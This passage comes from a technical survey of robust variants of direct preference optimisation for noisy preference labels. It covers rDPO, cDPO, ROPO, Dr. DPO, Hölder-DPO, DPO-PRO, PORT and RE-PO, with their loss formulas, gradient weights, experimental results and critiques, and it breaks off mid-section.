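rDPO gives a misranked pair more weight than DPO does, even if the pair looks mislabelled. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that its updates on a flipped pair are "more aggressive in the wrong direction". The method works only because correct labels outnumber flipped ones and get the same extra weight.

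Suppose the model has reached a margin of 4 in the true direction on many similar pairs, a tenth of which have flipped labels. The correctly labelled pairs push the margin up with a total strength of 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.129. The flipped pairs, whose margin is −4 as labelled, push it down with a total strength of 0.1 × 1.107 = 0.111. The net push is 0.018, the same as DPO's on clean data. With the flipped labels, the net push is −0.08 under plain DPO and −0.16 under cDPO, so both would reduce the margin.

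But that net push of 0.018 is a small difference between two much larger pushes, so a batch that happens to contain more flipped labels than expected can easily reverse it. For a given margin, flips cause 1/(1 − 2ε) times as much random variation in the loss under rDPO as under DPO. That is 1.25 times as much when 10% of labels are flipped and 5 times as much when 40% are.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues apply the same construction to reward models, rankings of more than two answers, and IPO. For IPO, the result is another squared loss with its target raised from ½ to ½/(1 − 2ε), which amounts to the change in β described above. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, extend the construction to a variant of DPO that scores each segment of an answer on five qualities, such as correctness and safety. They consider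 small errors in those scores more realistic than a complete reversal of the preference, so they also propose a loss that averages over random shifts in the scores.

### What the error bound guarantees

The proof above concerns an average over all the ways in which labels could have flipped. A developer has one dataset of limited size. For this case Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average reward of the trained model falls short of the optimum by no more than about

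C/(β(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

where n is the number of pairs, d is the number of trainable parameters, and C depends on β, the range of the rewards and how well the reference model covers the possible answers.

The result assumes that clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that flips are independent and occur at one known rate. It also assumes that the model is log-linear, which roughly means that training changes only the last layer of the network. The parameters must stay within a fixed range, and the sampled answers must be varied enough to estimate every parameter. For a full neural network, the paper's more general theorem has an extra error term that does not vanish as the dataset grows.

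To keep the bound constant as flips increase, n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor that Im and Li found for plain DPO. So rDPO corrects the result that training approaches as the dataset grows, but it does not reduce the extra data that noise requires. The theorem gives an upper limit on rDPO's error but no lower limit on DPO's. On a small dataset, the extra variance could increase the error by more than the correction reduces it.

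### Why rDPO can still fit wrong labels

Unlike the DPO loss, which is never negative, the rDPO loss has no lower bound. As the margin m grows, L(m) approaches zero but the subtracted bonus [ε/(1 − 2ε)] m keeps increasing, so the loss falls toward minus infinity. The gradient weight never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4.

This does no harm while the model has to treat similar pairs alike, because the flipped labels among them limit the margin. A large language model with enough training can instead memorise individual pairs and lower the loss on each one separately. The loss is then lowest when the model follows every recorded label, right or wrong, with as large a margin as possible. Plain DPO has a weaker version of the same problem, because its fading weight slows the growth of the margin to the logarithm of training time, at least in theory. Under rDPO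 the push never fades, so by the same reasoning the margin would grow in proportion to training time.

The error bound excludes this behaviour by assuming that the parameters stay within a fixed range. Real training runs don't guarantee this, so developers have to rely on stopping early or making few passes through the data. cDPO and the IPO version of the correction avoid this weakness because both have a finite target for every pair.

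### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Neither cDPO nor rDPO can learn the flip rate ε from typical preference data, so the developer has to guess it. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page for the current version of TRL lists rDPO as the "robust" loss and gives the allowed flip rates as 0 up to, but not including, 0.5.

The consequences of a bad guess follow from the formulas. Let q be the share of recorded labels that favour an answer and e the assumed flip rate. With unlimited data, cDPO learns a preference of e + (1 − 2e)q, and rDPO learns (q − e)/(1 − 2e). Take the earlier example, with a true preference of 90%, a true flip rate of 10% and therefore a recorded share of 82%:

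| Assumed flip rate | Preference learned by cDPO | Preference learned by rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 82% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 79% | 86% |
| 0.10 | 76% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 72% | 96% |
| 0.20 | 69% | no finite optimum |

In cDPO, a higher ε only weakens the learned preferences, and any value below one half preserves the order of the answers. In rDPO, underestimating the flip rate is safe because the result lies between plain DPO's result and the correct one. Overestimating it makes the model overconfident. If the assumed rate exceeds the share of labels recorded against the better answer, here 18%, no finite margin minimises the loss, even with unlimited data.

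This asymmetry matters because clear pairs have a lower flip rate than the dataset as a whole. Suppose the overall rate is 10% but almost all errors fall on near ties. rDPO with ε = 0.1 then overcorrects the clear pairs and pushes their margins up without limit. On an exact tie, where labels split evenly, rDPO learns a preference probability of 50% for any ε. Even a correct estimate of the average flip rate can therefore be too high for most of the dataset.

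Developers may also overestimate the average flip rate if they count every label that favours the worse answer as a flip. That count includes the chance variation that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for, so they set ε too high.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that ε is known, and suggest tuning it on held-out data in practice. Accuracy on held-out pairs is only a rough way to choose ε, because it measures whether the model ranks two answers correctly, while ε mainly changes how strongly the model prefers one to the other.

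### Tests on film reviews and dialogue

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a task where they could control the label noise. They trained a version of GPT-2 to complete IMDb film reviews positively, given the first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, a score between 0 and 1. The model wrote four continuations for each opening, which made six pairs, and they kept only pairs with a reward gap above 0.1. They flipped 40% of the labels at random and trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each.

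| Method | Average reward, step 200 | Step 400 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

On this task, rDPO completely removed the effect of the flips, and cDPO did worse than no correction, as the theory predicts. The theory may also explain IPO's low score. At 40% flips, IPO's target shrinks to a fifth of its clean value, so a β suited to clean labels would be five times too large.

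At the first step, with ε = 0.4, the gradient weight is 0.5 under DPO, 0.1 under cDPO and 2.5 under rDPO. All three gradients point in the same direction at that step, but rDPO's is 25 times as large as cDPO's. Optimisers such as AdamW cancel much of a constant factor, but differences in step size could still explain part of the gap. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because DPO's reward was 0.93 at step 200 and then fell, which does not look like merely slow training.

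The task is also close to ideal for rDPO. The flips follow the assumed noise model exactly, and the filter removed the near ties. Positive sentiment is a simple quality that all the pairs share, so correct labels easily outweigh flipped ones. The run covered the training data only 1.6 times, so the model had little opportunity to memorise it.

A variant of the experiment used the same losses to train a separate reward model and then applied reinforcement learning. The average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Smoothing therefore helped the reward model, although it hurt DPO on the same task. This is possibly because a reward model can still guide reinforcement learning well when its scores are smaller but correctly ordered, while in DPO a smaller margin produces a smaller change in the language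 model.

The second test used Anthropic's dialogues with their original labels and no added flips. An AI judge compared each model's answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. The table gives the improvement in win rate over the starting model:

| Method | GPT-2 large | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |

This test is more relevant to practice, because the noise is whatever the annotators actually produced. But the comparison favours rDPO. The researchers tried four flip rates for rDPO, from 0.1 to 0.4, and chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. They then ran cDPO only at that rate. Since 0.1 was the lowest rate tried, an even lower one might have done better. It is also well below the earlier estimate of 25% or more from annotator agreement on this dataset. The three methods also rank in the same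 order as their gradient weights at the start of training (0.63, 0.50 and 0.40). Without separately tuned learning rates, the test cannot distinguish a benefit of unbiasedness from a benefit of stronger training.

### Smoothing with and without a reference model

Xu and colleagues tested smoothing more recently, but not rDPO. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 pairs labelled by AI, without flipping any labels. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the models on IFEval.

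Besides DPO, cDPO and IPO, they tested SimPO, a loss that uses the average log probability per token and needs no reference model. They also tested a smoothed version of SimPO, which they call TPO-S, that applies the cDPO formula to SimPO's margin with ε = 0.05. They chose ε in advance because, in theory, any positive value makes the loss reach its minimum at a finite margin.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 8B |
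|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| cDPO | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| IPO | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| TPO-S | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

Smoothing lowered DPO's score on all three models, by 1.0 point on average. DPO had gained only about 1.5 points over the starting models, so smoothing removed roughly two thirds of the gain. Each drop is between two and four standard errors, estimated from the variation between seeds, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance alone. IPO, which also has a finite target, did about as badly as cDPO.

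For SimPO, smoothing coincided with an average gain of 1.1 points. The gain was 2.6 points on Ministral (p = 0.013) and 0.5 points on Qwen (p = 0.047), while the 0.3 points on DeepSeek were within the noise. It is unclear how much of this is due to smoothing, because the two methods also seem to differ in target margin, which the paper's settings give as 0.5 for TPO-S and 1.0 for SimPO.

To explain why smoothing helps SimPO but hurts DPO, Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO's reference model already limits its margins, so a further limit only removes useful training signal. This does not fit easily with their own theory, in which the reference model only shifts the starting point and DPO's margins grow without bound. A weaker version of their explanation is more plausible. SimPO may have more to gain from a limit because it moved much further from the starting model, 82 times as far as DPO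 in one of their experiments.

Their results on held-out preference pairs mostly agree with the IFEval scores. Across six combinations of model and dataset, cDPO scored below DPO in five, and TPO-S scored above SimPO in five. But the differences nearly disappeared when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations first, as developers usually do. On DeepSeek, every method then scored between 49.0% and 49.6%. On Ministral, TPO-S scored 50.4% against SimPO's 51.2%, and cDPO stayed one point below DPO.

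Xu and colleagues also varied ε in TPO-S from 0.01 to 0.2, using a single seed. The final margin fell steadily from 1,605 to 341, while the best accuracy on held-out pairs stayed between 49% and 52%. They conclude that the exact value of ε hardly matters as long as it is positive. But random guessing would give 50%, so a run that had learned nothing about the held-out pairs would have had about the same accuracy.

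## Losses that discount pairs the model strongly disagrees with

When the model strongly disagrees with a label, DPO, cDPO and rDPO all push it hard toward the label, and rDPO pushes hardest. Other losses push less as the disagreement grows, because a label that contradicts everything else the model has learned may well be wrong. These losses don't need an estimate of the flip rate, but the model also learns less from correct labels on difficult pairs.

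### Why symmetric losses tolerate random flips

Let ℓ(m) be any loss for a pair with margin m, so that ℓ(−m) is the loss for the reversed label. Suppose that the two always add up to the same constant C. If labels flip at random at a rate ε, the average loss for the pair is

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε [C − ℓ(m)] = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εC

Flips therefore multiply the clean loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant. If ε is the same for every pair and below one half, neither change affects which model has the lowest average loss.

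The DPO loss L(m) = −log σ(m) does not meet the condition. L(m) + L(−m) is 1.39 at m = 0 and 4.04 at m = 4, and it keeps growing. The simplest loss that does meet it is σ(−m), the probability that the model gives to the reversed label, because σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1. Its gradient weight is

σ(m) σ(−m)

This is DPO's weight multiplied by the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. It is 0.25 at m = 0 and falls to 0.018 at both m = 4 and m = −4, so a pair whose label the model assigns a very low probability gets as little weight as one the model has already learned.

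However, the best model under this loss differs from the best model under DPO. If a share q of labels favours an answer, the average loss is qσ(−m) + (1 − q)σ(m). This is linear in σ(m), so whenever q is above one half, the loss keeps falling as the margin m grows. DPO settles at a margin of 0.2 for a 55% preference and 4.6 for a 99% preference, while the symmetric loss pushes both margins up without limit, so the margins no longer reflect how strongly people prefer an answer, only which one they prefer. Heavy noise still requires more data, as it does with DPO and rDPO.

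### ROPO: a softer discount with filtering

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, use a gradient weight that corresponds to a mixture of the DPO loss and the symmetric loss:

ROPO loss = [4α/(1 + α)²] × [L(m) + α σ(−m)]

The setting α, which is at least 1, controls the strength of the discount, and the factor in front keeps the largest gradient weight at 1. With α = 10, the weight peaks near m = −0.2, drops to 0.38 at m = −4 and levels off at 0.33. Pairs that the model strongly disagrees with therefore always keep some influence, whether their labels are flipped or correct. Because the DPO part remains, random flips still shift the optimum somewhat.

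ROPO also alternates between training and filtering. The filtering step keeps a fixed share of the pairs, those with the lowest losses, and drops the rest. Liang and colleagues derive this rule by giving each pair an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, fixing the sum of the weights, and minimising the total weighted loss. Each of the best weights is either 0 or 1. The developer has to choose how many pairs to drop, which again requires some guesswork about the flip rate.

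Liang and colleagues argue that DPO separates good labels from bad ones poorly before training has converged, which is when the filter operates. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 30% of labels are flipped. DPO's optimum gives 54% probability to a correct label and 46% to a flipped one. If the model's probabilities are still off by 4 percentage points, the difference between the two can disappear.

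Both losses fall steadily as the margin rises, so on the same model they would rank pairs in the same order and drop the same ones. ROPO's loss can therefore improve filtering only through training, if it produces a model whose margins separate correct and flipped labels more clearly.

Dropping a pair also wastes its prompt, so ROPO generates new answers to the dropped pairs' prompts. It then uses rejection sampling to keep only some of the answers, with a criterion based on the same loss.

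Liang and colleagues tested the full procedure on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Llama 2, with three datasets. Reversing 40% of the labels lowered the win rate by at most 4%. The 2025 conference version of *ROPO* reports that the procedure beat every method it was compared with, under random flips and four more realistic kinds of noise, and that its lead was larger when the noise was heavier. These tests combined the loss, filter and new answers, so they do not show how well the loss works alone.

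### Dr. DPO's average over pairs

Wu and colleagues changed the way the loss averages over pairs. Their method, Dr. DPO, has one extra setting, β′:

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log [average of exp(log σ(m)/β′)]

The exponential simplifies to σ(m)^(1/β′). Differentiating the loss then gives each pair its usual DPO gradient weight multiplied by

w = σ(m)^(1/β′) / [average of σ(m)^(1/β′)]

Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, because their σ(m) is low. At the default β′ = 1, the loss is minus the logarithm of the average σ(m), and minimising it is equivalent to minimising the average σ(−m). Over a full dataset, default Dr. DPO therefore has the same best model as the symmetric loss. As β′ grows, the method approaches plain DPO. For β′ above 1, the optimal margin is finite and equals DPO's optimal margin times β′/(β′ − 1), so β′ = 2 doubles it. The average is normally taken within a training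 batch, and a batch of one pair gives w = 1, which is plain DPO.

Dr. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs the model fits best, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against "worst-case pairwise scenarios". In their example, a correct pair has a log probability of −0.1 and a flipped pair has −1.0. With β′ = 0.1, the weights are 2.0 and 0.0. They call this a worst-case distribution, but the worst case for the model would put the weight on the flipped pair. The mix-up comes from a sign. Maximising the loss over possible reweightings of the data gives the worst case, whereas Dr. DPO maximises the log probability, which gives the most favourable case. This is a sensible response to flipped labels, since it assumes that the pairs the model cannot fit are the mislabelled ones.

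On Anthropic's dialogues, Dr. DPO had the highest reward accuracy at every level of added noise. It scored 66.2% with no added flips, 2.6 points above DPO, and 58.8% with 40% of labels reversed, 3.6 points above DPO. rDPO scored between the two in both cases. Most of Dr. DPO's advantage over DPO was therefore present without added flips, and Wu and colleagues attribute that part to errors in the original labels.

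Dr. DPO's win rates look more impressive but are harder to interpret. An AI judge preferred its answers to the dataset's chosen answers 56.7% of the time with the original labels and 61.7% with 40% of them reversed. Resistance to noise would explain a stable win rate but not a higher one, which suggests that the comparison has an error of several points or that the two runs differed in some other way.

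### Hölder-DPO and the redescending property

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, take their criterion from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot greatly change. They ask how much the trained model would change if a small share of flipped pairs entered the data. A method is "redescending" if a flipped pair's influence goes to zero as the model's disagreement with its label grows. DPO is not redescending because its gradient weight on such a pair approaches 1 as the disagreement grows.

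Their replacement, Hölder-DPO, minimises the average of

−(1 + k) σ(m)^k + k σ(m)^(1+k)

where k is a positive setting. (The paper writes it as γ, the usual symbol for a target margin.) The formula comes from replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the ordinary DPO loss minimises between the data and the model, with a divergence that is less sensitive to outliers. Differentiating gives a gradient weight proportional to

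σ(m)^k σ(−m)²

which vanishes at very negative margins. At the default k = 2, the loss is −3σ(m)² + 2σ(m)³, and adding the same expression for −m always gives −1. Default Hölder-DPO is therefore another symmetric loss, and the argument about random flips applies to it exactly. So does the drawback that it ignores how strong a preference is.

Fujisawa and colleagues state that no earlier variant of DPO is redescending, including Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO's formula does not support this, because its gradient weight contains the factor σ(m)^(1/β′) and also goes to zero. In their theorem, the factor that makes Hölder-DPO redescending is σ(m)^k, which equals Dr. DPO's factor when k = 1/β′. The theorem also leaves out the terms that do not depend on the flipped pair. The older statistical definition of redescending is stricter. *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications*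 (2013) notes that the density power score, the kind of loss Hölder-DPO uses, is not redescending under the normal distribution.

Fujisawa and colleagues first repeated the film-review task that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used for rDPO. With 40% of labels flipped, Hölder-DPO reached an average reward of 0.94, and it beat DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. Its win over rDPO is surprising, because rDPO reached 0.99 at 40% flips in the original experiment. rDPO may have done worse here because Fujisawa and colleagues made three passes through the data instead of 1.6, which gave it more opportunity to memorise flipped pairs.

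They then trained two larger models on OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, again with 40% of labels flipped. GPT-4 judged the answers:

| Method | Ministral, 8B | NeMo, 12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Both methods that discount disagreement beat both that do not. Hölder-DPO's advantage over Dr. DPO is about as large as Dr. DPO's over DPO.

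Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to estimate the flip rate, which normally cannot be determined from preference data. They can do this because they also assume that a model of the clean data would give flipped labels almost no probability, which requires true preferences to be close to unanimous. If 40% of people really prefer the second answer, a label in its favour has a probability of 0.4, which is still 0.16 when squared. The assumption suits the film reviews better than most data because the researchers had removed pairs with similar scores.

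Even there, the estimate depends on k. With a true flip rate of 40%, the estimate was 24% at k = 2, 41% at k = 6 and 44% at k = 8. Fujisawa and colleagues put the flip rate in Anthropic's dialogues at about 25%, but this figure is uncertain for the same reason.

Winsorising, another technique from robust statistics, replaces extreme values with a less extreme limit. Applied to the DPO loss in the simplest way, it would give min(L(m), c). With c = 2.1, the gradient would match DPO's for margins above about −2 and be zero below that. Winsorized DPO (wDPO, 2026) takes its name from this technique. Its revised version, *CompassDPO* (2026), uses the margin to stabilise safety training and needs no separate reward model. *CompassDPO* objects that corrections to the loss as a whole do not account for how unreliable pairs distort the gradient of an entire batch.

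### Methods that really prepare for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation, the theory behind Dr. DPO's name, trains a model to do well on the worst dataset within some distance of the one at hand. If Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the distance, the worst case multiplies each pair's weight by a quantity proportional to exp(L(m)/τ), where a smaller τ allows a larger distortion. At τ = 1, the full gradient weight is then proportional to e^(−m). Here is how it compares with the other methods, with the weight at m = 0 set to 1 in each column:

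| Margin m | DPO | ROPO, α = 10 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Hölder-DPO, k = 2 | Worst case, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 55 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

A true worst-case method concentrates on the pairs that Dr. DPO ignores, so it is a poor defence against flipped labels but a reasonable one against a change in whose preferences matter. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) propose two worst-case methods to handle such a change. They point out that preferences vary between regions, demographic groups and languages, and change over time, so a model's users may have different preferences from the people who labelled its data. KLDPO measures the distance between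 datasets with Kullback-Leibler divergence. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far data points would have to move to turn one dataset into the other.

If a small group of users has unusual preferences, the model will disagree with their labels just as it disagrees with mistakes. A worst-case method gives these labels more weight and Dr. DPO gives them less. Before choosing a method, a developer therefore has to decide whether high losses are more likely to come from mistakes or from unusual preferences.

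Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, criticise earlier worst-case methods for guarding against too much. These methods can put weight on unlikely prompts and answers, and they often need approximations that depart from the original theory. Kim and colleagues' own method, DPO-PRO, keeps the prompts and answers fixed and considers only errors in the preference. It starts from an estimate q of the share of people who prefer the first answer, and assumes the true share could be anywhere within

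q ± √(ρ q(1 − q))

where ρ sets the width of the range. The loss uses whichever end of the range is worse for the current model. Unless the range reaches 0 or 1, this adds a penalty of √(ρ q(1 − q)) × |m| to the DPO loss. The penalty discourages large margins in either direction, most of all when opinion is evenly divided. If the range includes 50%, the best margin is zero. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO therefore treats any preference between about 35% and 65% as a tie.

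DPO-PRO's penalty protects against overconfidence, but it requires an estimate of how divided people are. With a single vote per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first, which gives every pair the same penalty rate.

They tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with a small Phi-3 model, taking q from a reward model and mixing it with the reversed preference. The table gives win rates from an AI judge:

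| Reversed share | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 36.2% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 29.0% |

DPO-PRO won only at 60% noise, where the training signal favours the worse answer in every pair, so a method that learns less from the data has an advantage. The paper says that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at all noise levels when a reward model judged the answers, but in its results at 30% noise, DPO-PRO scored 27.0% to 27.8%, below DPO's 28.2% and Dr. DPO's 29.1%.

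In a second task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote rules for deciding which women in a maternal health programme should receive phone calls. Without added noise, DPO-PRO scored lower than DPO (35% against 55%), but with 30% noise it scored higher (64% against 45%). As with Dr. DPO's win rates, it is hard to see why noise would improve its score so much, so the result needs repeating.

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, apply worst-case reasoning to rewards by subtracting a penalty from each answer's estimated reward. The penalty is larger for answers that appear in few comparisons, so it protects against scarce data rather than flipped labels. In a small navigation task, the penalty raised the average return by 6.9%, but a similar adjustment to the outputs of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model left preference accuracy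 unchanged at 58%.

### When the model is wrong and the label is right

Discounting pairs the model strongly disagrees with helps only if the model is more reliable than the label on those pairs. Relative to a pair at m = 0, a correctly labelled pair at m = −4 gets 28 times less weight under default Dr. DPO than under DPO. Suppose the model has learned to prefer long answers. The pairs that could correct this preference are the ones where a short answer won, and these now have negative margins. If the preference is strong enough, the loss will give these pairs too little weight to correct it. Whether a misranked pair is more likely to be mislabelled or just difficult depends on the flip rate and the model's accuracy, and a later section works through the calculation.

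Fujisawa and colleagues examined the pairs in Anthropic's dialogues that Hölder-DPO marked as mislabelled. Many involved harmful requests where both answers gave the requested information, and annotators had ranked such pairs inconsistently. These pairs are more like near ties or contested cases than simple mistakes. Plain DPO and Dr. DPO, trained without the marked pairs, both did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. Fujisawa and colleagues attribute this to simpler losses learning more effectively once most of the bad labels are gone.

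Early in training, the margin contains even less information about the labels, because the first differences between pairs depend heavily on which pairs the model happened to see. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, derive a condition under which a small discount is guaranteed to bring the average gradient closer to the clean-label gradient. For random flips, the flip rate ε must exceed the average of σ(−m) on correctly labelled pairs. This average is one half at the start, when all margins are zero, so the condition fails for any flip rate below 50%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that discounting at this point removes more good signal than noise.

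If correctly labelled pairs all had the same margin, the condition would hold once that margin exceeded log((1 − ε)/ε), or 0.85 at ε = 0.3. Plain DPO settles at this same margin under random flips. The condition therefore guarantees that discounting helps only once the model exceeds that margin, which usually means it is memorising individual labels. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so discounting could help earlier.

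The simplest remedy is a warm-up period. ROPO already includes one, because it trains the model before filtering any pairs. With Dr. DPO, a developer could start with a large β′, which is close to plain DPO, and lower it later. Wu and colleagues report that even without such a schedule, Dr. DPO learns faster than DPO in the early stages. This may be because margins are still small then, so the weights hardly differ. If the warm-up lasts too long, the model may memorise flipped labels before the discount begins.

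### Discounting tokens instead of pairs

Zhu and colleagues' own method, PORT, gives each token a separate weight. They argue that a rejected answer can contain correct reasoning and a chosen answer can contain errors, so a single weight per pair is too coarse. PORT ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability that the model gives them. At each position it compares the percentile rank of the token in the chosen answer, F_w, with that of the token in the rejected answer, F_l, and multiplies that position's contribution to the margin by

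1.5 × exp(−0.3 (F_l − F_w))

PORT lowers the weight when the model gives the rejected token a higher probability than the chosen one. Because it uses the model's probabilities directly, rather than their change from the reference model, the weights carry some information from the first step. PORT uses ranks in place of a theoretical weight that depends on the flip rate and the size of each token's gradient, both of which are hard to obtain. Across 8,752 tokens, the rank difference had a moderate correlation of 0.45 with this theoretical weight. PORT also matches tokens by position, which is crude when the two answers are worded differently.

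With 30% of labels flipped on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, Zhu and colleagues measured these win rates, averaged over three random seeds:

| Method | Llama 2, 7B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| cDPO | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| rDPO | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 61.6% | 52.5% |
| SamS (selects pairs during training) | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| PORT | 67.6% | 53.6% |

This is a favourable result for Dr. DPO from a group that did not develop it, though Dr. DPO did no better than rDPO on Llama. PORT came first on Llama and roughly tied with SamS on Qwen. In a further test on Anthropic's dialogues with 40% noise, PORT beat Dr. DPO by about 4 points, with both random flips and noise concentrated on close pairs.

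PORT's gains may not all come from identifying bad tokens. Since percentile ranks lie between 0 and 1, its weights range from 1.11 to 2.02, so every token counts for more than in plain DPO. When the two ranks are equal, the weight is 1.5, which has the same effect as raising β by half. Zhu and colleagues chose this factor of 1.5 by a search on held-out data. A fairer comparison would give plain DPO the same search over β, or run PORT with its weights scaled to average 1.

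## Finding and correcting suspect labels

Some methods estimate the probability that each pair's label is wrong, then drop the pair, change its weight or reverse the label. Dropping the pair, as Liang and colleagues do in ROPO's filtering step, is the cautious choice. Reversing the label keeps the information in a mislabelled pair, but adds an error whenever the original label was right.

### Early detectors

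Wang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), train several reward models on the same preference pairs. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score under every model and average the results. A clearly negative average suggests a wrong label, and an average near zero suggests a near tie. This method needs no trusted labels, but it requires several reward models, which DPO was meant to avoid. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ between the models, so it doesn't remove a bias that the annotators share.

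*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024) introduced PerpCorrect, which corrects the labels and leaves the loss unchanged. It compares the perplexity of the two answers under a language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability per token, so predictable text has low perplexity. If the chosen answer has a much higher perplexity than the rejected one, PerpCorrect treats the label as flipped and reverses it. This works only if the model assigns lower perplexity to good answers than to bad ones, so PerpCorrect first trains a separate model on a small set of trusted pairs. The experiments covered flip rates from 10% to 40% on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

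Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, describe a third early method, R3M, as one that models wrong labels as sparse outliers. The usual way to do this is to give each pair its own offset δ, which is zero or positive, and to train on

−log σ(m + δ) + λδ

A positive offset lets the model leave that label unfitted, and the penalty λ keeps most offsets at zero. For a given margin m, the best offset is log((1 − λ)/λ) − m, or zero if that is negative. With this offset, the gradient weight is DPO's σ(−m), capped at λ. For example, when λ = 0.3, a pair at m = −4 gets a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.98 under DPO. The offsets need no extra data or models, but the developer has to choose λ.

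### RE-PO: estimating labels and annotators together

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that annotator k records the true preference with probability η, the annotator's reliability, which is one minus the flip rate. The model being trained supplies a second opinion, p = σ(m), the probability that the chosen answer really is better. Bayes' rule combines the two into the probability that the label is correct:

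w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

A pair at m = −4 has p = 0.018. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the joint probability is 0.018 × 0.9 = 0.016 for a correct label and 0.982 × 0.1 = 0.098 for a flipped one, so w = 0.016/(0.016 + 0.098), or about 14%. If the reliability were only 0.7, w would be 4%. With a reliability of 0.9, w reaches 50% at m = −2.2, where the model's probability that the label is wrong is also 0.9.

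RE-PO uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. It computes w for each pair in a batch, then trains on a soft label that gives the chosen answer a share w and the rejected answer 1 − w. It also moves each annotator's η towards the average w of that annotator's labels. RE-PO requires no extra model or trusted data, though annotator identities help.

With the DPO loss, the gradient weight is w − σ(m), which is 0.12 in the example. At every margin, this equals the weight under the exact flip likelihood that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared with cDPO. RE-PO therefore amounts to training on that likelihood with a flip rate estimated separately for each annotator. As long as η exceeds one half, w is larger than σ(m), so RE-PO pushes towards every recorded label and only the strength of the push varies. Cao and colleagues' statement that a low w "flips the optimization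 direction" therefore does not follow from their formula.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates of η converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences. In practice the model learns from the same labels, and one vote per pair is not enough to distinguish flips from weak preferences. At the first step of DPO every margin is zero, so w equals η and the estimate does not change. As the model fits the labels, w rises, and η would approach 1 if the model memorised them all. Having several annotators makes the problem easier, because a careless one disagrees more often with a model that has learned mostly from the others. Cao and colleagues ran two controlled tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, taking GPT-4o's labels as the truth. They flipped some labels from a single simulated annotator in one test, and from only one of two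 annotators in the other. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones.

Their main experiments add no flips. They train on answers to UltraFeedback prompts and treat all the labels as the work of a single annotator. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

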